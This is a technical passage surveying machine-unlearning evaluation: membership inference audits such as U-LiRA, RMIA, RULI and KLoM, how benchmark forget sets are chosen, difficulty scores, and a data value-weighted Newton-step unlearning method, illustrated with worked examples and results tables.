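3. Record the probability p that each model gives to the example's correct label, convert it to log(p/(1 − p)), and fit a normal distribution to each group.
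4. Calculate the same number, o, for the model under test and compare how well the two distributions explain it.

With N for the normal density, μ₁ and σ₁ for the mean and spread among models that unlearned the example, and μ₀ and σ₀ for models that never saw it, the estimated probability that the developer deleted the example is

$$\frac{N(o;\mu_1,\sigma_1^2)}{N(o;\mu_1,\sigma_1^2)+N(o;\mu_0,\sigma_0^2)}$$

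If the means are 4 and 1, both spreads are 1, and the model under test gives 3.5, this probability is about 95%. After ideal unlearning, the two distributions would be the same, and the probability would be 50% for every deleted example.

Measuring privacy this way takes a lot of computation. Hayes and colleagues trained 256 image classifiers, each on a random half of CIFAR-10. They then ran unlearning 40 times on each classifier, each time removing a different set of 200 images from one class, for a total of 10,240 runs per method. They used half of the resulting models as shadow models and half as targets.

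Before unlearning, U-LiRA and the classifier on losses were each right more than 78% of the time. After unlearning with SCRUB or ℓ1-sparse (which pushes many of the model's weights to zero), the classifier's accuracy fell below 55%, which makes the model look nearly private, but U-LiRA's margin over guessing was two to three times the classifier's. The two attacks ranked the unlearning methods in a similar order, so the classifier may be good enough for choosing between methods that treat all examples alike. It is riskier for value-weighted methods, which deliberately treat examples unequally.

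The results also varied widely between examples, and every method left some deleted images easier to identify after unlearning than before. Unlearning can also go too far. In one experiment, Hayes and colleagues trained Google's language model PaLM 2 on 100 random strings and then unlearned them. The attack was least successful after two passes over the data. By the tenth pass, the attack had returned to its original accuracy because the strings now had conspicuously high losses.

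Hayes and colleagues tried to remedy this by stopping the unlearning of each string as soon as its probability fell to the average among models that never saw it, but the attack was still right more than 75% of the time. The probabilities of many strings kept falling after they were dropped from the update, probably because the model was learning to give any random string a high loss. This is a difficulty for any weighting scheme, because setting the strength of unlearning for each example does not fully control what happens to that example.

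### RMIA

The robust membership inference attack, or RMIA, needs far fewer shadow models. Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, first calculate how much more probability the target model gives to an example's correct label than shadow models do on average. They then compare this ratio with the ratios of many other examples z drawn from the same population. The score of example x is the share of these for which

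$$\frac{p_{\text{target}}(x)/p_{\text{shadow}}(x)}{p_{\text{target}}(z)/p_{\text{shadow}}(z)}\ge\gamma$$

where γ is a threshold of at least 1. For instance, if the target model gives x a probability of 0.9 and the shadow models average 0.6, the ratio is 1.5. With γ = 1 and a ratio that matches or exceeds those of 97% of the other examples, x scores 0.97. The shadow models correct for how easy the example is, and the other examples show whether a ratio of 1.5 is unusual. The attacker can also set the false alarm rate directly, since with γ = 1 a cut-off of 0.99 produces false alarms on about 1% of unseen examples.

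Zarifzadeh and colleagues tested RMIA on ordinary trained models, not on unlearned ones. They measured how often an attack scores a random training example above a random unseen one, which is 50% for guessing. The results on CIFAR-10 were:

| Shadow models | RMIA: training example scores higher | LiRA: training example scores higher | RMIA: found with no false alarms | LiRA: found with no false alarms |
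|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.6% | 53.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 71.0% | 67.0% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| 254 | 72.3% | 72.0% | 3.2% | 2.0% |

With one shadow model, RMIA has nearly its full average power, but only about a sixth of its power to identify examples with no false alarms. An evaluator who wants to find the few badly exposed examples still needs many models.

If unlearning works, RMIA should score deleted and unseen examples alike, again giving 50%. A result well below 50% is also a failure, because an attacker could reverse the decision rule and still tell the two groups apart. This can happen when examples are over-unlearned, since RMIA treats unusually high confidence as a sign that an example was in the training data, and over-unlearned examples have unusually low confidence. If some deleted examples have unusually high confidence and others unusually low, the result could average out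 to 50% even though unlearning failed. U-LiRA instead uses shadow models to estimate how unlearning affects each example.

### Average attacks and random forget sets

Naderloui and colleagues identify two practices that make unlearning look more private than it is. The first is testing with an average-case attack, which applies a single rule to all examples. The second is choosing the forget set at random, which yields mostly examples that an attacker could hardly identify even in the original model. They also warn against comparing unlearned models with retrained ones on accuracy alone.

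The RULI attack also fits separate distributions for each example, but it uses flexible curves instead of normal distributions. For its comparison, it replaces retrained models with models that never trained on the example but did unlearn other data. Unlearning shifts a model's outputs even on examples it never saw, so a retrained model is a poor guide to how an unlearned model responds to an unseen example. A separate "efficacy" test compares unlearned models with retrained ones to measure how closely unlearning imitates retraining.

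Naderloui and colleagues built a forget set from images that are easy to identify with an ordinary membership attack and images that are hard to identify. They then attacked only the easy ones, which they call "vulnerable". For comparison, they also attacked random images from one class. The table shows averages over ten runs on CIFAR-10, using their own implementation of U-LiRA. Guessing would give 50% in the accuracy column and 1% in the last column.

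| Unlearning method | Images attacked | Attack | Accuracy | Identified at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCRUB | Random, one class | U-LiRA | 53.8% | 1.1% |
| SCRUB | Random, one class | RULI | 53.3% | 1.7% |
| SCRUB | Vulnerable | U-LiRA | 62.8% | 8.6% |
| SCRUB | Vulnerable | RULI | 65.5% | 11.8% |
| ℓ1-sparse | Random, one class | U-LiRA | 50.2% | 0.5% |
| ℓ1-sparse | Random, one class | RULI | 51.7% | 1.4% |
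| ℓ1-sparse | Vulnerable | U-LiRA | 55.7% | 1.6% |
| ℓ1-sparse | Vulnerable | RULI | 54.4% | 1.4% |

The choice of images matters much more here than the choice between U-LiRA and RULI. U-LiRA identifies almost eight times as many SCRUB-deleted images when the targets are vulnerable, and it does slightly better than RULI against ℓ1-sparse. Using a per-example attack instead of an average-case one also matters a great deal. Averaged over four unlearning methods, RULI identified about 12 times as many vulnerable CIFAR-10 images as an average-case attack did at a 1% false-alarm rate.

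The ℓ1-sparse method looks nearly private in this table, but it does not imitate retraining. In the efficacy test, RULI distinguished the method's outputs from those of retrained models 81% of the time. The method's accuracy on similar vulnerable images in the retain set was also only 45%, compared with 96% for the retrained reference. A method can evidently hide deleted examples by forgetting unusual examples in general.

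RULI still requires training many shadow models (90 in these experiments). Naderloui and colleagues estimate that, for 1,200 target images, it takes 36 times as much computation as training one shadow model, compared with about 270 times for U-LiRA. They say attacks on single examples may be impractical for large language models.

### Comparing output distributions with retrained models

Evaluators can also measure the distance between an unlearned model and a retrained one directly, without an attacker. For neural networks, they compare outputs rather than parameters, because reordering a network's neurons changes its list of parameters but not its outputs. The forgetting score in the NeurIPS competition was one such measure. Another is KLoM ("KL divergence of margins"), which *Attribute-to-Delete* (Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues, 2024) introduced together with an unlearning method called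 datamodel matching.

To calculate KLoM, they train 100 models without the forget set. They train another 100 on all the data and unlearn the forget set from each. For every example they record each model's margin, which is how strongly it favours the correct class over the others, and sort the margins into 20 bins. If P(b) is the share of retrained models in bin b and Q(b) the share of unlearned models, the score for that example is

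$$\sum_b P(b)\,\log\frac{P(b)}{Q(b)}$$

A score of 0 means that the two sets of margins fill the bins identically. Even two batches of retrained models would rarely score exactly 0, because the margins from 100 models fall into the bins a little differently each time. Georgiev and colleagues replace empty bins with a tiny probability, which limits the score to about 12. They report the average and the 95th percentile separately for the forget set, the retain set and unseen data, so a few badly handled examples are less likely to go unnoticed.

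KLoM detects a failure that U-LiRA misses. Suppose unlearning damages a model so badly that it gives the same output for every input. U-LiRA's shadow models are damaged in the same way, so the attack labels every example "deleted". It is right about all the deleted examples and wrong about all the unseen ones, so its accuracy is 50%, the same as if unlearning had worked perfectly. Georgiev and colleagues produced nearly this result by running gradient ascent so aggressively that accuracy on unseen images fell by 20%. KLoM gives such a model a bad score because its outputs differ from those of retrained models.

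The measure also shows why a single stopping point suits few examples. When Georgiev and colleagues followed individual images during SCRUB, different images came closest to their retrained outputs at different times, and many then moved away again. Datamodel matching avoids this by predicting what a retrained model would output for each example, then training towards that prediction. It came close to full retraining on KLoM, while older methods often scored worse than the unchanged model. These results support treating deleted examples differently from one another, but the right treatment depends on how far each example's current output is from its retrained output, which its value for test accuracy doesn't measure.

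KLoM has limits as a privacy measure. It reduces each output to one number, and its score does not translate directly into an attacker's chance of success. It also needs 200 training runs, which restricts it to small models.

### Comparing the model before and after deletion

The tests described so far give the attacker only the unlearned model. In practice, people may also have used the original model and kept its outputs. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (Fu, Naderloui and colleagues, 2026) uses both models to classify examples as forgotten, retained or unseen.

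The attacker trains a shadow model, unlearns some of its training data, and records the probability the model gives to each example's correct label before and after unlearning. This probability tends to stay high for retained examples and stay lower for unseen ones, and it falls for forgotten ones. A small neural network learns to tell these patterns apart, using either the two probabilities or their sum and difference. The attacker doesn't need to know the target model's architecture or its unlearning method.

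Fu and colleagues tested the attack on models after exact retraining. It sorted 92.5% of examples correctly on Tiny-ImageNet, 80% on CIFAR-100 and 59% on CINIC-10, another collection of small images, compared with 33% for guessing. Its accuracy on CIFAR-100 was lower against SCRUB, at 74%, because retraining removes more of a deleted example's influence, which makes the change easier to see. The lower accuracy therefore doesn't mean that SCRUB is better at unlearning. A high success rate shows that deletion revealed some information, but it can't show that the unlearning was incomplete.

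Of the three defences tested, dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, gave the best balance between privacy and accuracy. The other two were publishing only the predicted label and training with differential privacy.

### People who did not ask for deletion

Benchmarks rarely test the privacy of the retain set, although unlearning can reduce it. Many methods train the model further on the retained examples, which can strengthen the traces they leave in it. NegGrad+, for example, raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set. Hayes and colleagues found that this made the U-LiRA attack more successful on nearly 70% of the retained images they examined. SCRUB also made a significant share of them easier to identify. Tsiolakis and colleagues, by contrast, found that SCRUB had little effect on retained data. However, they used a single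 classifier for all examples, so decreases in privacy risk for some examples could have hidden increases for others.

Fu and colleagues report that retraining can also have this effect. On CIFAR-10, a standard attack identified 80% of the retained images as training data before deletion and more than 90% afterwards. But this rate covers only retained images, so it would also rise if the attack classified more images overall as training data.

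Cohen and colleagues prove that the problem can be much worse. They construct a task that an algorithm can perform once on a data set without letting anyone reconstruct even 1% of the records. If the curator then honours deletion requests by perfect retraining, an attacker who controls a few records can reconstruct almost all the others. The number of records the attacker must control grows with the data set, but it can grow arbitrarily slowly.

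A simpler version of their attack, which needs many more records, shows how this is possible. Each of n people has a number, and a secret list contains the numbers of half of them. The attacker adds 3n copies of every number to the data. The curator publishes how many numbers have a count that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, such as 2, 5 or 8.

At first every number occurs 3n or 3n + 1 times, so the count is 0. The attacker then asks the curator to delete two copies of Bob's number. If Bob is on the secret list, his number now occurs 3n − 1 times, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, and the count rises to 1. If he isn't, it occurs 3n − 2 times and the count stays at 0. Deleting a third copy resets the test, and the attacker moves on to the next person. Adding a little noise to the count would hide the result of testing Bob alone. But the attacker can test many overlapping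 groups of people and combine the results, which reveals almost the whole list unless the noise is very large.

The task is artificial, and the proof does not show that image classifiers or language models leak in this way. Cohen and colleagues also say that some existing unlearning algorithms remain safe. They object to using perfect retraining as the definition of safety. They propose instead that someone who sees the original model and then requests deletions should learn nothing about the remaining data beyond what the original model and the deleted records reveal. Publishing an exact sum meets this requirement, because the new sum can be calculated from the old one and the deleted number. U-LiRA, RULI and KLoM cannot test for it, since a model passes all three when it matches one retrained without the deleted data.

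## Which examples do benchmarks ask models to forget?

The forget set can affect a result as much as the unlearning method does. The forget set matters especially for value-weighted unlearning, which differs from uniform unlearning only if the deleted examples differ in value.

### Random examples, classes, people and topics

Tests on image classifiers mostly delete random examples, so the forget set has roughly the same mix of data values as the training set and contains few high-value examples. Feldman and Zhang's results for CIFAR-100 imply that a random 500 of the 50,000 training images would include about 180 with a memorization score above 0.25. On average, at most about ten of these would raise accuracy on some test image of their class by 15 points or more.

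If the forget set is a whole class, such as every dog image, weights based on leave-one-out values would be close to zero for nearly every image, because removing one dog image leaves all the others in the training set. But a model retrained without any dog images never predicts "dog", which lowers test accuracy by up to 10 points when there are ten equally common classes.

Other benchmarks delete everything about one person, as TOFU does with its invented authors. The 20 questions about an author may support one another, but nothing in the retain set can replace them. Their value depends almost entirely on the evaluation set. It is high if the evaluation questions are about that author and probably close to zero if they are about anyone else.

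WMDP deletes text on biosecurity and cybersecurity, and MUSE deletes the Harry Potter books and news articles. Documents on the same topic or from the same source overlap heavily, so any one of them is likely to have a low value. Unlike the other benchmarks, WMDP tests whether the model has lost hazardous knowledge, not whether it matches a model retrained without particular documents.

### What a random forget set can hide

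Suppose that 500 of 50,000 training images are influential, in the sense that a model retrained without them gets them right only 10% of the time. It gets the other images right 95% of the time, whether or not it trained on them. An unlearning method matches the retrained reference on ordinary images but leaves the influential ones untouched, so the model still gets all of those right. Two forget sets of 500 images give these results:

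| Forget set | Influential images | Forget accuracy, reference | Forget accuracy, unlearned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 5 (on average) | 94.15% | 95.05% | 0.9 points |
| Influential only | 500 | 10% | 100% | 90 points |

The method fails completely on every influential image, but the random set shows a gap of less than one point, which an evaluator could easily dismiss as noise. In *Challenging Forgets*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) deleted ten different random sets, each 1% of CIFAR-10, and the retrained model's forget accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 0.69 points. About one random set in eight would, by chance, contain two or fewer influential images, which would shrink the gap to under 0.4 points.

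One remedy is to report the worst example instead of the average. *Statistical Roughness-Informed Machine Unlearning* (Partohaghighi, Marcia and colleagues, 2026) compares the class probabilities of the unlearned and retrained models for each deleted example, adds up the absolute differences, and takes the maximum over the forget set. If an influential image has a probability of 1.0 for its correct class after unlearning and 0.1 after retraining, its score is 1.8, with 0.9 from the correct class and 0.9 from the others. The average over the random set above is only 0.018, but the maximum is 1.8. However, a maximum can depend on one noisy prediction, and it doesn't measure influential examples that the random draw left out.

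### Random and targeted deletion in linear models

Mahadevan and Mathioudakis (2021), in *Certifiable Machine Unlearning for Linear Models*, made an early controlled comparison of deletion patterns. They trained logistic regression on six data sets, ranging from about 12,000 to 9.9 million training examples. For each deletion, they picked a class, either at random or the same one every time. From that class they deleted either a random example or the one with the largest norm (the one whose features lie farthest from zero). They used the norm as a rough sign of influence because measuring each example's real effect on accuracy would have taken too many retrainings.

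The effect of deletion was first measured on retrained models, before any unlearning method was tested. When deletions were spread evenly over the classes, test accuracy hardly changed even with nearly half the data gone, and fell only after more than 90% was deleted. Deleting from a single class lowered accuracy much sooner, especially when the deleted examples had large norms. On HIGGS, a particle physics data set, deleting 10% of the data this way lowered accuracy by 10%. On images of handwritten 3s and 8s, the same drop required deleting 37.5%.

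They then compared three methods. "Influence" is the Newton step of Guo and colleagues, calculated from the deleted data. "Fisher" takes a similar step calculated from the retained data and can add noise to the parameters. DeltaGrad stores every step of the original training and estimates what each would have been without the deleted examples. For each data set, they chose three deletion sizes that lowered the retrained model's accuracy by 1%, 5% and 10% under the most harmful deletion pattern.

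Larger deletions widened the range of accuracy differences between unlearned and retrained models on the deleted data. On photographs of cats and ships, removing everything in one Newton step was five times as fast as retraining. Splitting the deletion into eight smaller steps usually brings the result closer to the retrained model, but it was only 1.03 times as fast as retraining. Overall, Influence was the fastest method and Fisher came closest to retraining, while DeltaGrad was stable but weaker.

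Mahadevan and Mathioudakis conclude that the trade-offs between speed, accuracy and faithful deletion are much sharper for worst-case deletions than for random ones. Their main evidence for this contrast comes from the retrained models, because they chose the deletion sizes for the method tests using only the worst-case pattern. Their reasoning is still sound, because even a method that does nothing will look accurate if deletion barely changes the retrained model. Most of the harm in their worst case came from emptying one class, so it reflects class balance at least as much as the influence of individual examples.

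### Worst-case forget sets for neural networks

Fan and colleagues looked for difficult forget sets directly. They give each training example zᵢ a selection weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, with the weights adding up to the desired size of the forget set, and solve two nested problems:

$$\min_{w}\ \sum_i w_i\,\ell(\theta(w);z_i)+\gamma\lVert w\rVert^2$$

$$\theta(w)=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \sum_i\bigl[(1-w_i)\,\ell(\theta;z_i)-w_i\,\ell(\theta;z_i)\bigr]$$

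The second line trains a model θ(w) to have a high loss ℓ on the selected examples and a low loss on the rest. The first line then shifts the selection towards examples whose loss stays low anyway, and a small γ term stabilizes the search. After about 20 rounds, the examples with the largest weights form the worst-case forget set.

The table shows their results, in percent, for deleting 10% of CIFAR-10. The average gap covers the same four measures as in Mirlach and colleagues' results. "Relabels" means the method trains the model on altered labels for the deleted images.

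| Method | Relabels | Forget accuracy, random set | Average gap, random set | Forget accuracy, worst-case set | Average gap, worst-case set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | No | 94.72 | 0 | 100.00 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | No | 94.92 | 2.00 | 100.00 | 1.37 |
| EU-k (retrains only the last layer) | No | 97.66 | 4.04 | 99.32 | 3.28 |
| CF-k (fine-tunes only the last layer) | No | 99.98 | 4.36 | 100.00 | 0.08 |
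| SCRUB | No | 87.58 | 9.91 | 99.99 | 0.82 |
| ℓ1-sparse | No | 95.66 | 2.31 | 99.98 | 1.72 |
| Random labels | Yes | 96.41 | 4.38 | 98.07 | 24.88 |
| Boundary expanding | Yes | 98.81 | 4.28 | 80.53 | 34.70 |
| Boundary shrinking | Yes | 94.28 | 6.84 | 70.25 | 37.22 |
| SalUn | Yes | 98.52 | 1.89 | 99.04 | 24.51 |

SalUn has the smallest gap of the nine methods on random sets and CF-k the sixth smallest. On worst-case sets, CF-k has the smallest and SalUn the sixth smallest. Nearly all of SalUn's gap there comes from the attack, which labels 96% of the deleted images as unseen after SalUn but labels all of them as training data for the retrained reference, even though the reference was never trained on them. Relabelling makes the model behave strangely on ordinary images, and Fan and colleagues say it gives a false sense of effectiveness.

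CF-k changes the model so little that it still classifies 99.98% of randomly deleted images correctly, about 5 points more than the reference. On the worst-case set, that small change is enough to match the reference on all four measures. Worst-case sets therefore expose methods that change the model too much, but they can't detect one that changes it too little.

### Why "hard to forget" does not mean "valuable"

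The retrained reference classifies the whole worst-case set correctly because it learns the same things from the rest of the training data. The pattern holds for other data sets. On CIFAR-100, the error rate on the deleted images after retraining was 25% for random sets and 0.1% for worst-case sets. On Tiny-ImageNet, the rates were 36% and 0.8%. The worst-case images are like the deleted circles in Triantafillou and colleagues' example.

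Fan and colleagues confirmed that the worst-case set is redundant by training models without it. On CIFAR-100, models trained on the remaining 90% or 95% of the images were more accurate than a model trained on all of them. In a collection of celebrity photographs used to train models to predict whether someone had blond hair, the worst-case set contained a large share of blond women. They are easy to classify because most blond people in the collection are women.

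So these examples are hard to forget and have little or no value as a group, at least for test accuracy. By contrast, an example that is rare overall but typical of a small subgroup may have a high value. A model retrained without it may also get it wrong, so an unlearning method has something to remove.

Fan and colleagues suggest that the results are a reason to rethink defining exact unlearning as retraining, because retraining fails to "unlearn" these sets. Under the usual definition, however, a correct answer that the retained data support does not count as a failure to unlearn.

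The same issue arises with image generators. Fan and colleagues took 100 prompts, each combining one of ten objects with one of ten painting styles, and made a model unlearn ten of them. The model could still produce the images when the ten were worst-case prompts, but not when they were chosen at random. It probably still learned most of the objects and styles involved from the remaining prompts.

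### Scores that predict difficulty

Other researchers define difficulty by how long unlearning takes or how well it works. Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that examples are harder to unlearn from an image classifier when it has memorized them strongly, or when their internal representations are entangled with those of the retain set. Strongly memorized examples leave a clear trace that unlearning must remove, because retrained models tend to get them wrong. The worst-case sets are also "hard", but they leave no such clear trace, because retrained models get nearly all of their images right.

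Sepahvand, Thudi and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Per-Instance Privacy for Machine Unlearning*, derive a score from differential privacy. An example's privacy loss P is an upper limit on how much the distribution of trained models differs with and without it. The score adds up contributions from each training step, which are larger when the example's gradient is larger. For unlearning by further training on the retain set with added noise, they prove that k steps are enough if

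$$k\ \ge\ A\,\ln\frac{B\,P+C\,\varepsilon_1}{\delta-\varepsilon_2}$$

Here δ is the remaining difference the developer will accept, ε₁ and ε₂ reflect how far the original training was from converging, and A, B and C are constants. Because of the logarithm, an example with twice the privacy loss needs at most A ln 2 extra steps, or about 0.7A.

The proof covers only one deleted example at a time, and the known limits for groups were too loose to tell easy sets from hard ones, so Sepahvand and colleagues tested the score experimentally. They ranked the training images of CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and formed five forget sets of 1,000 images with different average privacy losses. Sets with higher losses took more passes to come within 5% of the retrained reference, even with ordinary training that adds no noise.

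Privacy loss correlated strongly with several simpler scores, including the model's average confidence in the correct label during training (Zhao and colleagues' stand-in for memorization), the size of the example's gradient, and the size of the prediction error partway through training. The scores agreed less on the hardest examples. When Sepahvand and colleagues took the 600, 1,000 or 2,000 hardest images by each score, the sets chosen by privacy loss took longest to unlearn.

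For language models, Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, base their score on circuits, the internal connections that matter most for a given answer. They use Fan and colleagues' optimization to find an easy and a hard group of examples, and extract a circuit for each group. If an example's circuit has similarity s_E to the easy circuit and s_H to the hard one, its difficulty is

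$$\frac{1-s_E}{(1-s_E)+(1-s_H)}$$

For instance, similarities of 0.8 and 0.4 give a score of 0.25, which indicates a fairly easy example. Hard examples relied more on layers close to the model's output, and easy ones on earlier layers.

Cheng and colleagues then replaced TOFU's standard forget set with easier or harder ones. They measured efficacy as 100 minus the word overlap between the model's answers and the true ones. Across four unlearning methods, efficacy averaged 57.8 on the standard set, 61.1 on the easy set and 43.7 on the hard set. The standard set covers the whole range of difficulty and is about average overall, so a good TOFU score may be a poor guide to how well a method unlearns the hardest questions. But any drop in overlap raises efficacy, and the measure does not compare the model with a retrained one, so part of the difference could come from answers that are easy to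 guess.

The circuit score agrees poorly with another difficulty score for language models, which measures how little an answer's probability shifts after a small change to the model's parameters. Their correlation was −0.27, though it would be strongly positive if they measured the same property. So the evidence for agreement comes mainly from image classifiers and from scores that all reflect how strongly an example affected the model during training. None of these scores estimates data value, because an example can strongly affect the model without changing its test accuracy.

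### When 5% of the forget set is enough

Which examples a method uses may hardly matter on topic-based benchmarks. In *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran RMU and NPO on small random subsets of WMDP's forget sets. NPO trains the model to disprefer the deleted text. The table shows the percentage of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge that the model got wrong after unlearning. A model that guessed would get 75% wrong.

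| Data used for unlearning | RMU, biology | NPO, biology | RMU, cybersecurity | NPO, cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.4 | 35.4 | 55.5 | 55.5 |
| Full forget set | 69.5 | 74.1 | 73.6 | 68.2 |
| Random 10% | 72.4 | 74.5 | 74.0 | 68.2 |
| Random 5% | 72.0 | 72.5 | 73.3 | 67.2 |

The differences between 5% and 100% are small, and models kept about as much general knowledge. On MUSE, subsets as small as 5% also reduced word-for-word memorization about as much as the full set. Choosing the subset more carefully barely helped. With RMU on the biology questions, choosing the 5% by gradient size gave a score of 72.6, by typicality 73.8 and by memorization 69.5, compared with 72.0 for random subsets (standard deviation 1.8).

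Smaller sets need more passes. RMU normally makes one pass over the full biology set, but a 1% subset needed more than 70 passes to match the result. Those passes are equivalent to at least 0.7 of a full pass, so using the subset reduces computation much less than it reduces the number of documents.

Pal and colleagues trace the effect to keywords. They had a language model pick the words most related to biosecurity from a subset, and unlearning on those words alone produced most of the effect. They suspect that the documents are strongly correlated and that the effect would shrink if the documents were independent.

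Later training on unrelated tasks, such as school mathematics, in some cases brought the hazardous knowledge back faster and more fully in models that had unlearned only a subset than in models that had unlearned the full set. Both groups resisted adversarial prompts about equally well.

Using a random 5% of the documents is the same as giving them a weight of 1 and the rest a weight of 0. If that works as well as uniform weighting, a value-weighted method could match uniform weighting on WMDP even if its values were random. This result does not extend to deletion requests from individuals, because WMDP tests knowledge of a topic, and a model can lose that knowledge while still revealing whether a particular document was in its training data.

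### When similar examples stay in the training data

Redundancy also matters when the copies are in the retain set. This can happen by accident. Khan and colleagues found that a random split of MMBench leaves copies of about half the deleted questions behind. In *Forgetting Similar Samples*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) created the redundancy deliberately. They built three image collections in which each target image had several altered versions, and a set of questions and answers in which each target had 50 paraphrases.

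For the images, they deleted only the target, retrained from scratch, and used a reconstruction technique to recover training images from the model. The recovered image still closely resembled the target when the training data contained similar images, but no longer resembled it when there were none. For language models, they tested eight unlearning methods. The model's answers to the target question almost always stayed closer to the original answer when paraphrases of the target remained in the training data than when there were none.

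Xu and colleagues conclude that even retraining fails to meet the original definition of unlearning, because the target's influence survives through similar examples. This stretches the definition, since the retrained model learned only from data that nobody asked to delete. The privacy concern is still real, because deleting one photograph does little for a person if near-copies remain. One of their remedies is to delete the most similar images as well, which changes the request and could remove other people's data.

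Near-copies also cause problems for value-based weights. Like the duplicates a and b, each copy has a leave-one-out value near zero, whether a deletion request covers one copy or all of them. A method that sets its weights from these values alone would treat both requests the same.

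## How does data value-weighted unlearning work, and what did its tests show?

Data Value-Weighted Unlearning (DVWU) is based on the observation that deleting some examples harms a model much more than deleting others. He and colleagues illustrate this with a linear classifier trained on 35 points. They name five points whose removal lowers accuracy and two whose removal raises it. Removing most of the others makes no difference. DVWU converts such data values into weights that scale each deleted example's share of an existing unlearning update.

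### The weighting rule

Let qᵢ be the value of example i, and q⁺ the smallest positive value in the original training data. The weight of example i is

$$v_i=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } q_i<0\\ 0 & \text{if } q_i=0\\ \alpha\,q^{+}/q_i & \text{if } q_i>0\end{cases}$$

The developer chooses α, which is above 0 and at most 1. Setting it below 1 keeps the least helpful of the helpful examples from getting the same weight as a harmful one. Suppose that α is 0.5, the smallest positive value is 0.0001, and a request covers five examples:

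| Data value | Effect on the model | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | Slightly helpful | 0.5 |
| 0.001 | Helpful | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | Very helpful | 0.005 |
| 0 | None | 0 |
| −0.002 | Harmful | 1 |

The mean weight is 0.311, compared with 1 under uniform weighting, and the harmful example accounts for almost two thirds of the total.

Weight times value is the same for every helpful example, here 0.00005. If performance falls in proportion to the weight, each helpful deletion therefore lowers it by that same amount, however valuable the example was. If the values of the three helpful examples add up, fully unlearning them would lower performance by 0.0111. DVWU would lower it by only 0.00015, because it leaves nearly all of the most valuable example's influence in the model.

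The training example with the smallest positive value sets the scale of the weights. If the training data also included an example with a value of 0.00001, the weights of all three helpful examples would fall to a tenth of their size, even if nobody asked to delete the new example. The weight also jumps from 1 to 0 when the value rises from just below zero to exactly zero.

How often each case occurs depends on how the values are calculated. If performance is measured as accuracy on 1,000 test items, leave-one-out values can only be multiples of 0.001. Most examples then have a value of exactly zero and cause no parameter update. Nearest-neighbour Shapley values average many small fractions and are rarely exactly zero, so most examples get either a weight of 1 or a small positive weight.

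### The weighted Newton step

He and colleagues mainly apply the weights to the Newton step for linear models. They delete m examples in each round from a training set that originally had n. In round t, the parameters θ change as follows:

$$\theta_t=\theta_{t-1}+\frac{1}{n-tm}\,H_t^{-1}\sum_{i\in F_t}v_i\bigl(\nabla \ell(\theta_{t-1};z_i)+\lambda\theta_{t-1}\bigr)$$

Fₜ is the set of examples deleted in that round, and ℓ is the loss on one example. The constant λ sets the strength of a penalty on large parameters, and Hₜ is the Hessian of the average loss on the remaining data. When every weight equals 1, the update is the batch version of the one by Guo and colleagues.

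A model with one parameter shows the effect of the weights. If it is fitted to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 by minimizing squared distance with no penalty, the parameter is their average, 4. Deleting the 10 with a weight of 1 moves the parameter by (4 − 10)/3 = −2, to 2, which is exactly the average of the remaining numbers. With a weight of 0.05, the parameter moves by only 0.1, to 3.9.

The full procedure has five steps:

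1. Train the original model, save its parameters and Hessian, and calculate the data values and weights.
2. When a deletion request arrives, add up the weighted gradients of the deleted examples, skipping those with a weight of 0.
3. Subtract every deleted example's contribution from the Hessian, including those with a weight of 0, and take the Newton step.
4. Remove the examples from the training data. If the developer uses dynamic values, recalculate the values and weights of the remaining examples.
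5. Calculate the gradient of the loss on the remaining data at the new parameters. If its size exceeds a set threshold, retrain from scratch on the remaining data.

The gradient in the last step, called the gradient residual, is zero for a fully retrained model, so its size measures the remaining error. He and colleagues say the developer doesn't need to check it every round. In their tests with added noise on the first synthetic data set, the residual grew from round to round but stayed below the threshold for both linear models, so these tests didn't require the fallback to retraining.

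The residual influence can build up over successive rounds because each Newton step uses only the gradients of newly deleted examples. If a valuable example gets a weight of 0.005 in the first round, no later step targets the influence left behind until the developer retrains the model.

He and colleagues obtain certified unlearning by adding noise in one of two ways. In output perturbation, the developer adds noise to the parameters before publishing them but keeps a noise-free copy for predictions and the next round. In objective perturbation, the training loss includes a random term from the start, as in the method by Guo and colleagues. Every later model then contains the noise, which may lower its accuracy.

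The Newton step also has limits that the weights don't remove. Inverting the Hessian takes computation that grows with the cube of the number of parameters, so doubling the parameters requires about eight times as much computation. Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2025) show that in high-dimensional models, the number of Newton steps needed increases when the forget set grows along with the training data, but DVWU takes only one step per round, however many examples the round contains.

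### Fixed and recalculated values

A developer can calculate the data values once and reuse them, or recalculate them after every round. He et al. call these static and dynamic valuation. Static values need less computation but become outdated as the data change.

The duplicates a and b from the earlier three-point example both start with a leave-one-out value of 0. If a request for a arrives first and a request for b later, static valuation gives both a weight of 0, and the parameters never change, although retraining without them would lower accuracy. Dynamic valuation recalculates b's value after a is gone, raising it to 0.2, so b gets a positive weight. But if α is 0.5 and the smallest positive value is 0.0001, that weight is only 0.00025. The recalculated value is correct, but the rule gives high-value examples small weights, so b's influence stays almost the same. If both requests arrive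 in the same round, both weights are set before the recalculation, so neither changes.

Recalculation can also push a weight outside its intended range of 0 to 1, because q⁺ comes from the original data. If an example's value later falls to 0.00002, the formula gives it a weight of 0.5 × 0.0001/0.00002 = 2.5, so the code would need to cap the weights.

Recalculating every value from scratch after each round could take longer than the unlearning itself. He and colleagues use HSV-KNN for dynamic nearest-neighbour values, a method from Zhang, Xia and colleagues' *Dynamic Shapley Value Computation*. According to *A Survey on Data Markets* (2024), heuristics based on the similarity between examples can update Shapley values quickly after a deletion, with a small loss of accuracy.

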